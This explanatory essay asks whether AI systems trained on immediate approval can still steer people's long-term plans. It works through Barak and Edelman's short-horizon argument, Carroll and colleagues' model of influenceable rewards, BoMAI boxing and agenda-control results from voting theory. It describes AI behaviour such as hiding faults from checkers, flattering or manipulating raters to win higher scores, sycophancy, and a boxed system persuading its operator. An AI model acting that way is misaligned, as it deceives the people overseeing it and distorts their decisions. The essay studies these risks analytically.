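# How AI systems rewarded for immediate approval can shape people's long-term plans

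## The claim that AI is safe if people keep the long-term planning

Developers train most chatbots partly on how people judge an answer soon after reading it. The score does not include what the answer leads to a year later, so these systems have a very short reward horizon, which is the length of time over which consequences count toward the training reward. Some researchers think this makes them safer. They propose that AI should do bounded tasks that someone can judge on their merits, while people make the long-term plans for companies, countries and careers. This leaves open whether the AI's work changes those plans.

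Suppose a woman who runs an industrial pump company has to write its ten-year plan. Over six weeks, she asks an AI system for forty memos on competitors, factory sites, and which markets may grow. She reads each memo the day it arrives and marks it out of ten, and the developer trains the next version of the system on marks like hers. Whether the company is thriving or has failed by year eight has no effect on the system's reward. She writes the plan herself and her board approves it, but most of what she knows about the choices in it came from the memos.

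### Barak and Edelman's argument

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a careful case for dividing the work this way, in answer to the fear that AI systems with aims of their own would overpower humanity. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard who now also works at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. He and Edelman sort goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Writing software, designing a bridge or producing a scientific paper is a short-term goal, because others can evaluate the product as it stands. Setting a strategy for a company or a country is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until it has been carried out.

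They then imagine two firms. In one, a human chief executive works with an "AI advisor" that simulates the effects of decisions and perhaps makes suggestions. It has to explain each suggestion using a measure that people can understand, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. The other firm lets an "AI CEO" set its strategy. Its plan resembles a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify, so the firm's board would have to follow it blindly.

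Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI CEO would win, because they expect diminishing returns to intelligence at long horizons. Elaborate weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as they forecast further ahead, until a rule of thumb does as well. They argue that companies and countries are chaotic in a similar way. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Heads of firms with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man and doctors about 1.2, yet the company heads earned three times as much. If strategy depended mainly on raw information processing, one would expect the heads of large firms to come from the very top of the scale. This is weak evidence, because selection for any other quality would also lower the average. Edelman, writing on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, later agreed that it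 might be the weakest point in the article.

Their other argument is about training. If a system is rewarded only after a hundred steps, and each step has a 5 per cent risk of a dead end, about 0.6 per cent of attempts reach the end, so the system gets almost no rewards to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to build powerful systems with short-term objectives. They argued that such training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal helped the system score. Their example is a coding system that, once in use, also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it and pass easily from then on. But training scored each task separately, so it never rewarded the system for giving up one score to improve later ones.

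This leads to their strongest claim, that short-term machines "cannot by design have any long-term goals". In a footnote, they acknowledge that training on short episodes might still produce a long-term goal by accident, but they think avoiding this would be easier for developers than aligning a system built to care about the distant future.

On LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the standard method for training AI on human ratings, agreed that short, well-defined decisions would suit AI best but doubted that the horizons would stay short. A coding system might get good marks by hiding faults from whoever checks its work in the first hour. If the owner finds out weeks later, labels those cases as failures and trains on them, the system may stop hiding faults, or it may learn to hide them so well that nobody notices within weeks either. In both cases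 training now includes consequences weeks away, and a firm that declines to train this way risks losing ground to one that does. Edelman answered that hidden faults hurt the firm that uses the system, so it has the same reason to guard against them as against shoddy accounting.

Christiano has since become more worried. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), an account of his November lectures, describes models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

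Another commenter asked how easily a human with an AI advisor turns into an "AI with a human peripheral". OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, says this could happen through competition, which rewards owners who give up control if managers only slow a company down. It could also happen while managers still make the decisions, and the 2022 argument doesn't address that possibility.

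### What remains if the system has no long-term goal

If Barak and Edelman are right about goals, the system that writes the pump maker's memos has no plan for her company, and training never gave it a reason to form one. It may still have influence, meaning that people come to believe, want or plan different things with the system than they would without it. Influence can be good, as when a memo improves her plan by correcting her mistaken idea of a competitor's costs.

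The 2022 essay discusses influence only once, under the heading "social manipulation", where it argues that superior intelligence does not help much in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. One reader replied that people are better than other dogs at getting a bone away from a dog, because they can distract it or offer it something it wants more. The comparison is also weak because the company head, unlike the dog, is asking for advice and has done so forty times.

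Part of the trouble is that people use "short-horizon" to describe three different things: how soon the training reward comes, how long the task takes, and how long the output's effects last. The memos are short-horizon in the first two senses, since she marks them the same day and the system writes each one in minutes, but long-horizon in the third, since they bear on a factory that will run for decades. A coding agent may have a long task with short-lived effects, such as a day's work on a program that its user deletes within the week. In what follows, a short-horizon (or "myopic") system is one trained only on immediate judgments of each output by people or programs, with no credit for later effects, regardless of how long those effects last.

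Barak and Edelman noticed that a bridge has to stand for a long time, but replied that engineers can test its stability before it is built. This is a good answer for bridges, but by their own definition it fails for a ten-year strategy, because nobody can assess a strategy until it has been carried out. When the company head rates a strategy memo, she is guessing how the advice will turn out, and her guess becomes the reward. In the comments, a reader raised a related case, a system whose reward depends on predicted long-term results. Edelman called it a possible "middle ground" between short-term and long-term AI, though closer to the long-term kind. MONA, a training method that pairs immediate reward with an overseer's judgement of where an action will lead, deliberately uses a similar arrangement.

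### How approval ratings train a chatbot

The usual procedure has three stages. A developer first trains a large network to predict text, which gives it its knowledge and fluency. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. From thousands of these choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a number *r*, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a person would pick. In the common version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

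1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88 per cent. In the final stage, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

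These systems are trained on immediate approval, a rating that a person or a reward model gives soon after an output appears, before anyone knows its long-run results. A rater can mark a memo down for an error she sees, but not for leaving out an option she has never heard of. She may also give higher marks to a memo that supports her views, in which case training favours sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

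Developers currently reward models for approval and for results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. A computer can't check a memo on where to build a factory in 2031, so training for that kind of work relies more on approval.

### Where influence could come from, and how it would work

A system has an incentive to influence people when changing them raises its reward, so that training favours doing it. Suppose readers give eight out of ten to memos that leave them confident and six to memos that leave them uneasy. Training then favours memos that produce confidence, whether or not the facts warrant it. This incentive remains under a short reward horizon, because the change in the reader comes before the rating. A short horizon does remove the incentive for changes that would raise the reward only later, such as building up a reader's trust over a year so that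 she accepts one large recommendation. Barak and Edelman's faulty-test example is of this delayed kind.

A system can also influence long-term plans as a side effect that training neither rewards nor aims for. Business books and magazines contain many stories of firms that grew by buying their rivals and few of firms that stayed small and did well. A system that learned from those texts might keep bringing up acquisitions in its memos, and the ten-year plan could tilt towards acquisitions as a result.

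Selection among versions of a system happens outside the training reward. A vendor might run two versions of its advisor for a year and keep the one whose customers renew their contracts more often. That version may give better advice, or it may have left its customers unable to manage without it. Training never rewarded a memo for leading to a renewal, but the vendor chose between the versions using a result that took a year to appear, so the whole process has a longer horizon than the reward. This resembles Christiano's worry about lengthening horizons, except that the developer need not change the training.

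A developer can weaken an incentive by changing the reward, but that doesn't address side effects, which don't depend on the reward, or selection, which happens after training ends.

Any of these causes can affect a plan through selective framing, agenda-setting or dependence. Selective framing presents true information in a way that makes some considerations more prominent than others. For example, a memo might open with the 12 per cent that a new plant would save and mention only in the sixth paragraph that there is a single supplier of castings. Agenda-setting determines which options or questions people consider, and in what order. If every memo compares expansion in Asia with a merger and a licensing deal, the company head may never ask whether to sell the pump business. Dependence, which develops more slowly, is reliance that leaves the user less able or willing to judge or plan without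 the system. For example, the company head's strategy staff might stop making their own forecasts and, after two years, no longer be able to tell a weak memo from a strong one.

### What it means for a plan to stay in human hands

Whether any of this undermines the safety claim depends on what people are supposed to keep. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that writers on the subject seldom define control, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and set new ones when circumstances change. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The paper's examples include curated online content that shapes how users see the world, and decision-making skills that weaken after long use of AI, neither of which requires an AI with ambitions or even a very capable one.

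People control a plan in the weakest sense if a person has the final say. The company head has it, as does any leader with an AI advisor of the kind Barak and Edelman describe, because humans make the decisions in their model. A stronger sense requires that she understand the plan, and Barak and Edelman ask for something like this when they want each recommendation tied to a measure that people can interpret. OpenAI now treats understanding as a safety issue in its own right. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say AI should leave people in control in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the post's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

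A stricter test is whether she could have reached a different plan, and a plan that passes the first two tests can still fail this one. She may be able to defend every line of the plan to the board without ever having learned that a sale was possible. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she controls how the company pursues its goals but has lost some control over which goals it pursues. They stress that control exists at several levels, and that one always has to ask who has it and at which level.

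This standard would be too strict if it required her to plan without any outside influence, since consultants and the trade press also frame choices. Being able to have planned otherwise seems to come in degrees, so the sensible comparison is with the advice she would otherwise have had. If the memos narrow her options more than her old sources did, she has lost some of her ability to plan otherwise, and having the final say does not restore it.

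### How far AI has moved beyond short tasks

The 2022 essay treated short tasks as the natural role for AI, but AI can now manage much longer tasks than it could then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the usual measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is based on how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months for the leading models on METR's original chart. In November 2026 METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and are becoming harder to measure.

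The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter task lengths in messy everyday work.

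The results on judgement are more relevant to strategy. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Barak and Edelman have a mixed record. They wrote that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had had little success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics. However, computers can check the answers in those fields, and Barak and Edelman did predict that AI's advantage would lie in work that someone can grade.

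Even a task that would take a person several days is short compared with a ten-year plan, and the system may still be rewarded as soon as the task ends. But the system does more before anyone checks its work. A system that carries out a whole market study on its own makes hundreds of choices about what to look up and what to leave out, and the company head rates only the finished document.

Barak's emphasis has shifted. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that AI has arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could secure it. He is reassured that there is little scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use them to monitor each other. In forum comments from the same year, he explains that this works because current models basically do the task in front of them. He would change his mind if models had persistent long-term goals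 that stayed the same across roles, or if everybody switched to talking to one system with full context. He also calls a human-centred world a choice that people can make.

This claim is more modest than the one in the 2022 essay. The essay relied on design, whereas Barak now relies on an observation about present models, which he wants developers to keep checking. The new claim also concerns collusion and hidden goals, but the pump maker's plan could go wrong without either. A monitor told to look for sabotage would find nothing to report in forty accurate memos that never mention selling the company.

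## What theory says about reward horizon and influence

The 2022 essay argued that training on short tasks gives a system no reason to form long-term goals. It assumed that the rater's judgment is fixed. But an AI system's output can change how the rater judges later output, and perhaps how they judge that same output. A system might then score well by changing the rater's judgment, and a short reward horizon may or may not prevent this.

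*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem with a mathematical model. It starts with the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food but later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up satisfied, but she might have been horrified by that outcome when she gave the first instruction.

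### A model of a person whose standards can change

Researchers usually describe step-by-step choices with a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in situation s, takes an action a, arrives in a new situation s′ and receives a score R(s, a, s′). The scoring rule R never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same reader can give the same memo a four on Monday and an eight on Friday. The system's actions can change θ as well as s.

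A designer now has to decide whose judgement counts, the earlier person's or the later one's. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect add up the ratings that people give at the time, usually in the form of clicks:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₂) + …, for H steps.

Here H is the reward horizon, counted in steps.

As before, influence is a difference from what would have happened without the system. Let π be a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. People change under π₀ too, because they grow older and talk to their friends. A policy influences a person if it alters the probabilities of how her standards develop:

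P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

Carroll and colleagues say an incentive for influence exists when every policy that earns the highest possible reward influences the person. This is broader than the usual sense, which requires that the influence help raise the reward. They deliberately include accidental side effects because an earlier simulation of a recommender system suggested that these are not always harmless. Below, "incentive" has the usual, narrower sense.

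### Bob at one, two and three steps

Bob does not naturally believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can either show him some or do nothing. Showing him theories makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural disbelief or leaves him there. When Bob is a nonbeliever, he rates being shown theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at +10. When he is a believer, he rates them at +100 and −100. So if the system keeps showing him theories, he judges the first time as a nonbeliever and every later time as a believer.

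| Horizon | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Influence |

Mixing the two actions never earns more than the best entry in each row. With three steps, for example, waiting for one step and then influencing Bob twice earns only 10. Over H steps, constant influence earns 100H − 200 and constant inaction earns 10H, so influence earns more once H exceeds about 2.2. At ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. The system then turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist despite his strong initial objection, because nine later steps of enthusiasm outweigh it.

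The paper gives a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would want the system to influence Diana and leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical. The model can show when influence increases the system's reward, but people still have to judge whether that influence is good.

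Another of the paper's examples is closer to the pump maker's memos. A person now rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced she would rate them 25 and 20. In both states she prefers to be left alone. Over one step, the system does best by leaving her alone. Over two steps, it earns 25 by influencing her first and then doing nothing, compared with 10 for doing nothing twice, because the influence makes her rate more generously. If training gave the memo-writing system credit for all forty marks together, early memos that flattered the company head into marking generously could raise the total even if they scored lower themselves. With credit for one memo at a time, each memo would be rewarded only for its own mark.

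### What a shorter horizon changes

Earlier researchers gave conflicting advice about the reward horizon. Some recommended very short horizons to avoid influence, others constructed one-step systems that still had an incentive to influence people, and one proposal was to lengthen the horizon instead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects that can work against each other.

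A shorter horizon limits the kinds of influence that a system can discover in training. If changing someone in a certain way takes N steps, a system trained with a horizon shorter than N steps never completes the change, so training cannot reward it. For example, training on single memos can't reward a twenty-memo campaign for persuading the company head that her strategy staff are unreliable, but it could still reward every memo in the campaign if each one happened to please her.

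A shorter horizon also leaves influence less time to pay off. Changing a person often costs some reward at first, as it did with Bob, and a system with few steps left cannot earn it back. The paper's Theorem 1 gives the other side of this, a condition under which influence is sure to pay if the horizon is long enough. It applies to a world with finitely many situations, in which every action has a certain result and the person has two possible states, her original θ and a changed θ′ from which she cannot return. Write r̄ for the average rating per step in the long run:

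r̄ = the limit, as h → ∞, of (the sum of the first h ratings) / h.

Let s₀ be the situation at the start and s′ the situation just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max_σ r̄(σ, s₀, θ) > ε,

where σ ranges over all the policies that never change her. In words, once she has changed, the system can get a higher average rating from her than it could ever have got by leaving her as she was. Then, for sufficiently long horizons, every policy that maximises the sum of her ratings changes her.

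This is because the system loses points only once for changing her, but gains the advantage at every step. An advantage of 2 points a step makes up for a loss of 500 points after 250 steps. The theorem does not quite cover Bob, since he reverts when the system leaves him alone, but his ratings follow the same pattern.

The theorem's assumption that the person can't change back is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice. The condition on ratings looks easier, because it only requires that a changed person give slightly higher ratings on average. A company head who has come to trust her memos might give 8.2 where she used to give 8.0. But she can also lose that trust. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is.

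However, a short horizon can also encourage influence, because it leaves out later losses that would discourage it over a longer horizon. There may therefore be no simple rule for choosing a safe length. In one of the paper's cases, inaction earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. From two to five steps it can, but influence earns less in total than inaction. Influence earns more from six to fifteen steps, and less again from sixteen steps onwards.

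Different kinds of influence also have turning points at different reward horizons. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of misleading headlines may let the system learn to make the service addictive.

### Why one step is not short enough

The paper uses misleading headlines as an example of influence that increases reward at the shortest possible horizon. Suppose a trusting reader gives a sensational headline 12 points and a sound article 10, but gives everything 5 once a headline has disappointed her. A system with a one-step horizon shows her the headline. Over two steps, starting with the headline earns 12 + 5 = 17 points and showing two sound articles earns 20, so a system with a two-step horizon does better by keeping her trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

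The system is not rewarded for the reader's loss of trust, which is a side effect of pursuing the click. The paper's broad definition of an incentive includes such side effects, but the usual definition does not. A system writing a strategy memo could do similar damage by leaving out an awkward risk to make the memo read more smoothly. Extending the reward horizon by one step would not correct this, since the company head may not learn of the risk for years.

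A one-step system can also have an incentive in the narrow sense, depending on when the person gives the rating. In the table above, Bob rated each act from the state he was in before it. Suppose he rates it afterwards instead. If the system shows him conspiracy material, the believer gives it +100. If the system does nothing, natural Bob gives it +10. Influencing Bob now earns more reward even at a horizon of one step, and natural Bob's rating of −100 isn't counted because he has already become a believer when he gives the rating.

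Ordinary preference ratings resemble this case, because people read an answer before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings can lead a chatbot to win over its raters by any available means, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Suppose a memo convinces the company head that labour costs should decide the choice between two factory sites. She already believes this when she rates the memo, so it looks excellent to her if it analyses labour costs well.

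How close the resemblance is depends on how much a reader changes in a few minutes, and one memo will rarely change anyone as much as Bob changed. In the comparisons used to train reward models, the rater also reads a rival answer before choosing, which can expose a slanted answer unless both have the same slant. Carroll and colleagues call the match between their model and real training methods approximate. They list preference training among the methods that collect ratings after the influence and also among those with a one-step horizon. It can belong to both groups because the horizon determines which consequences count, while the timing of the rating determines whether the rater judges them before or after being influenced.

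One possible fix, using only the judgement the person had before the system affected her, can lock her into that judgement. If Bob starts out as a believer, a system that serves his initial standards keeps him one, and would work to restore his belief if he lost it. Relying on the earlier judgement can also lead to changes the person later regrets. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, once a poet, he rates every step at −10.

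Carroll and colleagues compare eight such ways of deciding whose judgement counts and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal permits only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as inaction, so for both Bob and Diana the system does nothing.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon. In 2016 YouTube picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, and it looked ahead only through that prediction. But Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains its predictions on what users then do, the system moves towards the choices that a long-horizon system would make. The proof assumes accurate predictions and users whose habits stay stable, so real services may fall well short of this. It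 is still a reason not to treat predicted long-term results as the safe "middle ground" that Edelman described, at least when the predictions come from the system's own record. Training experiments have found that repeated retraining can also expose a short-horizon system to incentives in other ways.

### Arguments that short horizons do help

Years before the 2022 essay, Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent, which comes close to Barak and Edelman's ideal. The agent estimates the rating an overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. It pursues no outcome of its own. If the overseer is careless, the agent's work is probably poor, but it has no wrong goal to defend and so less reason to hide its mistakes. The overseer can also give low ratings to actions that would take control away from people.

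Such an agent addresses the problem with Bob by relying on a forecast of what the overseer would say about a proposed action under normal conditions. Making him easier to please afterwards does not raise that forecast. This works well for a proposal to drive across a bridge, because the overseer can consider the drive without taking it. But he has to read a memo to consider it, and reading it may change his mind. He could judge a description of the memo instead, or a developer could ask someone other than the intended reader to judge it, which would at least separate the person who rates the memo from the person who acts on it. The agent is also still limited by what the overseer can recognise.

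*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), a design intended to give an extremely capable system nothing to gain from power over the outside world. It relies on physical isolation as well as a short horizon. The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

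The system chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode. The operator gives all of that reward before anything the system writes can affect the outside world. A plan to gain money or power outside would therefore bring the system no reward, even if it could see exactly how to carry the plan out.

The system also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and this is the difficult part. A clever system might suspect that its reward is really the number stored in the computer's memory, and might trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the system favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world along with the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Given this assumption, they prove that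 a system with a strong enough penalty on memory will almost certainly settle eventually on models in which outside events can't affect its reward.

This proof covers the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the period before that. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world. In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) tested the memory assumption indirectly by comparing successful programs on ten simulated control tasks. Larger environments tended to need larger networks, which they present as preliminary evidence.

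The result supports a narrow version of Barak and Edelman's claim, since it describes conditions under which even a very intelligent system has nothing to gain from taking over. But the operator is in the box with the system, which still has an incentive to change his mind before he enters the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the system has an incentive to be convincing. It has an incentive to be correct only as far as he can tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one. When he leaves, he may act on what he read. Cohen and colleagues point out that the system can affect the outside world only by making him its agent, "knowingly or unknowingly".

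Cohen and colleagues do not consider a convincing but faulty answer very dangerous. If the fault emerges, the operators can go back into the room with a better understanding of the problem, get a new proposal, and ask the system for the best argument that the proposal will fail. This is reasonable when faults come to light quickly, but a company following a ten-year plan might discover the fault in year eight, long after building a factory. Cohen and colleagues also consider the possibility that the system might threaten the operator with some disaster outside, and reply that he could prevent it by doing nothing once he leaves. That protection is not much use to someone who asked for advice because she has to act.

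The pump company has no sealed room either, so its head may read a memo at ten, discuss it with her sales director at lunch and mark it at five. By then the memo has changed the sales director's opinion, which has in turn influenced the mark. The system's reward horizon is still one memo, but it now includes other people's reactions to that memo.

A different argument is that advice can be highly optimised without being optimised to get people to accept it. A navigation program looks for the fastest route whether or not the driver will follow it. In principle, a developer could build a strategy adviser in the same way, by rewarding it for accurate forecasts or favourable verdicts from independent experts, and not for the client's agreement.

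This is a sound point about what is possible, but when the system is trained on the client's own ratings, the reward doesn't separate the quality of the memo from how much it persuaded her. The company head's rating reflects both. Having independent experts rate the memo would help, though a persuasive memo might sway them too.

### What the theory leaves out

These models describe the policy that would earn the highest possible reward. Training produces an imperfect policy, so a real system may miss a kind of influence that would increase its reward, or learn a habit that never increased it. The numbers for Bob and Diana are also invented. They prove that a given rule can go wrong, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies with data from real people.

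The comparison with an inactive system is also hard to apply. A recommender has to show its users something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of "doing nothing" in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. If the system were inactive, the company head would go back to her consultants and the trade press, so the measured influence depends on what they would have told her.

A more serious gap for long-term plans is that the model defines influence as a change in how a person evaluates the system's actions, so it misses cases where her plan changes but her standards don't. If forty memos never mention a sale and she still judges them as strictly and fairly as before, then by the paper's definition the system has not influenced her.

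A system may have no incentive to change a person, even when the change counts as influence under the definition. An incentive exists only if every policy with the highest reward influences the person. Suppose a memo that includes the sale and one that omits it would both get an eight, but only the one that omits it would change how she thinks about her choices. One of the best policies then leaves her thinking unchanged, so under the theory there is no incentive. The system will still write one of the two memos. Its choice may depend on the texts it learned from, and her marks won't correct that choice because both memos get the same mark.

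## How the order and choice of options can determine a plan

Decades before AI advisers existed, economists and political scientists studied, mostly in committees and referendums, how a decision can depend on which options people see. They found that whoever chooses what the others vote on, and in what order, can often determine the result without taking away anyone's vote.

### Three directors and three plans

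Suppose the pump company's board has three directors, who must choose between expansion in Asia, a merger and a licensing deal.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Asia | Merger | Licensing |
| Ben | Merger | Licensing | Asia |
| Clara | Licensing | Asia | Merger |

Anna and Clara prefer Asia to the merger, Anna and Ben prefer the merger to licensing, and Ben and Clara prefer licensing to Asia. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each director's ranking is consistent. The chair holds a vote between two plans, then a second vote between the winner and the plan she held back.

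| First vote | Plan held back | Winner if directors vote for the plan they like better | Winner if directors think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia or merger | Licensing | Licensing | Merger |
| Merger or licensing | Asia | Asia | Licensing |
| Licensing or Asia | Merger | Merger | Asia |

If the directors vote for the plan they prefer in each round, the plan that enters last always wins. The results change when they think ahead. In the first row, Anna can see that Asia would beat the merger but then lose to licensing, which she likes least. So she votes for the merger, which goes on to beat licensing. But each plan still wins under some order, and a chair who knows how the directors think can pick that order.

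The chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of votes only because the group's preferences form a circle. If Clara preferred the merger to Asia, the merger would beat both other plans and win in any order. A chair who wanted licensing would then have to keep the merger off the list, and licensing would beat Asia by two votes to one.

A company head who decides alone can also end up with circular preferences if she compares plans by counting the points in their favour. If the plans rank on cost, growth and risk as they did for the three directors, whichever plan she considers last wins on two points out of three. She can avoid this by considering how much better each plan is on each point. If she has a stable ranking of the plans, the order of the memos makes no difference, and only leaving a plan out can change her choice.

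### How far a series of votes can lead

Most plans differ by degree, so researchers often treat a plan as a point on a map with two or more axes, such as the share of sales abroad and the share of pumps the company makes in its own factories. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers plans closer to it. One plan beats another if more voters' ideal points are closer to it.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a startling result about such maps in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). Unless there is a plan that no other plan can beat, any two plans x and y are connected by a finite chain

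x = z₀, z₁, z₂, …, zₖ = y

in which a majority prefers each plan to the one before it. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore start from the present plan and get to any other, however extreme.

An unbeatable plan exists only by an unlikely coincidence. A median line is a line across the map with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a plan is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it. If three directors' ideal points form a triangle, each side is a median line. The three sides have no point in common, so every plan can lose to some other plan.

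In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences. He also showed that an agenda can lead a group to a plan that every member likes less than some other available plan. In an invented example, a company's three directors reach such a plan in three votes. Anna would like the company to make 40 per cent of its sales abroad and 40 per cent of its pumps in its own factories. Ben's ideal figures are 60 and 40, and Clara's are 50 and 60. The table shows how far each plan is from each director's ideal, in percentage points.

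| Plan | Sales abroad | Own production | Anna | Ben | Clara | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50% | 47% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | |
| First proposal | 40% | 52% | 12.0 | 23.3 | 12.8 | Anna, Clara |
| Second proposal | 62% | 63% | 31.8 | 23.1 | 12.4 | Ben, Clara |
| Third proposal | 62% | 18% | 31.1 | 22.1 | 43.7 | Anna, Ben |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, and at the end all three directors are much further from what they want than when they started.

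This requires special conditions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the agenda-setter must know everybody's preferences and that voters must be willing to back a plan they barely prefer. Ben, for example, supports the second proposal because it is 0.2 points closer to his ideal. The agenda-setter must also be free to make large changes, like the cut in own production from 63 to 18 per cent. When the voters' ideals are arranged so that a central plan is almost unbeatable, leading voters away from the centre takes a long and elaborate series of votes. It is harder still if each proposal can differ only slightly from the last.

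The voting procedure also affects the result. Under ordinary parliamentary rules, the final vote includes the present plan, so the agenda-setter can't pass a proposal that would lose to the present plan in a direct vote. That rule would have protected the three directors from the third proposal, since all of them prefer the present plan to it.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) found that an agenda-setter who makes one proposal at a time, adapting each to what has already passed, gets her favourite outcome wherever the voting starts. This is true even when all the voters look ahead and she can't commit herself to future proposals, provided that preferences meet a condition that holds when there is a rich range of possible policies. Researchers had also thought that voters who look ahead could keep an agenda-setter in check. A series of memos,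 each written after the last decision, is more like these adaptive proposals than like a fixed list of motions.

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out agenda-setting on a real decision in the 1970s. They belonged to a large flying club that was going to vote on how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. They designed an agenda around their own preferences, and it affected which aircraft the club bought. The case is weak evidence, because nobody could hold the same meeting again with a different agenda. Their paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), concludes that within some range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly how the influence worked.

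### Take it or leave it

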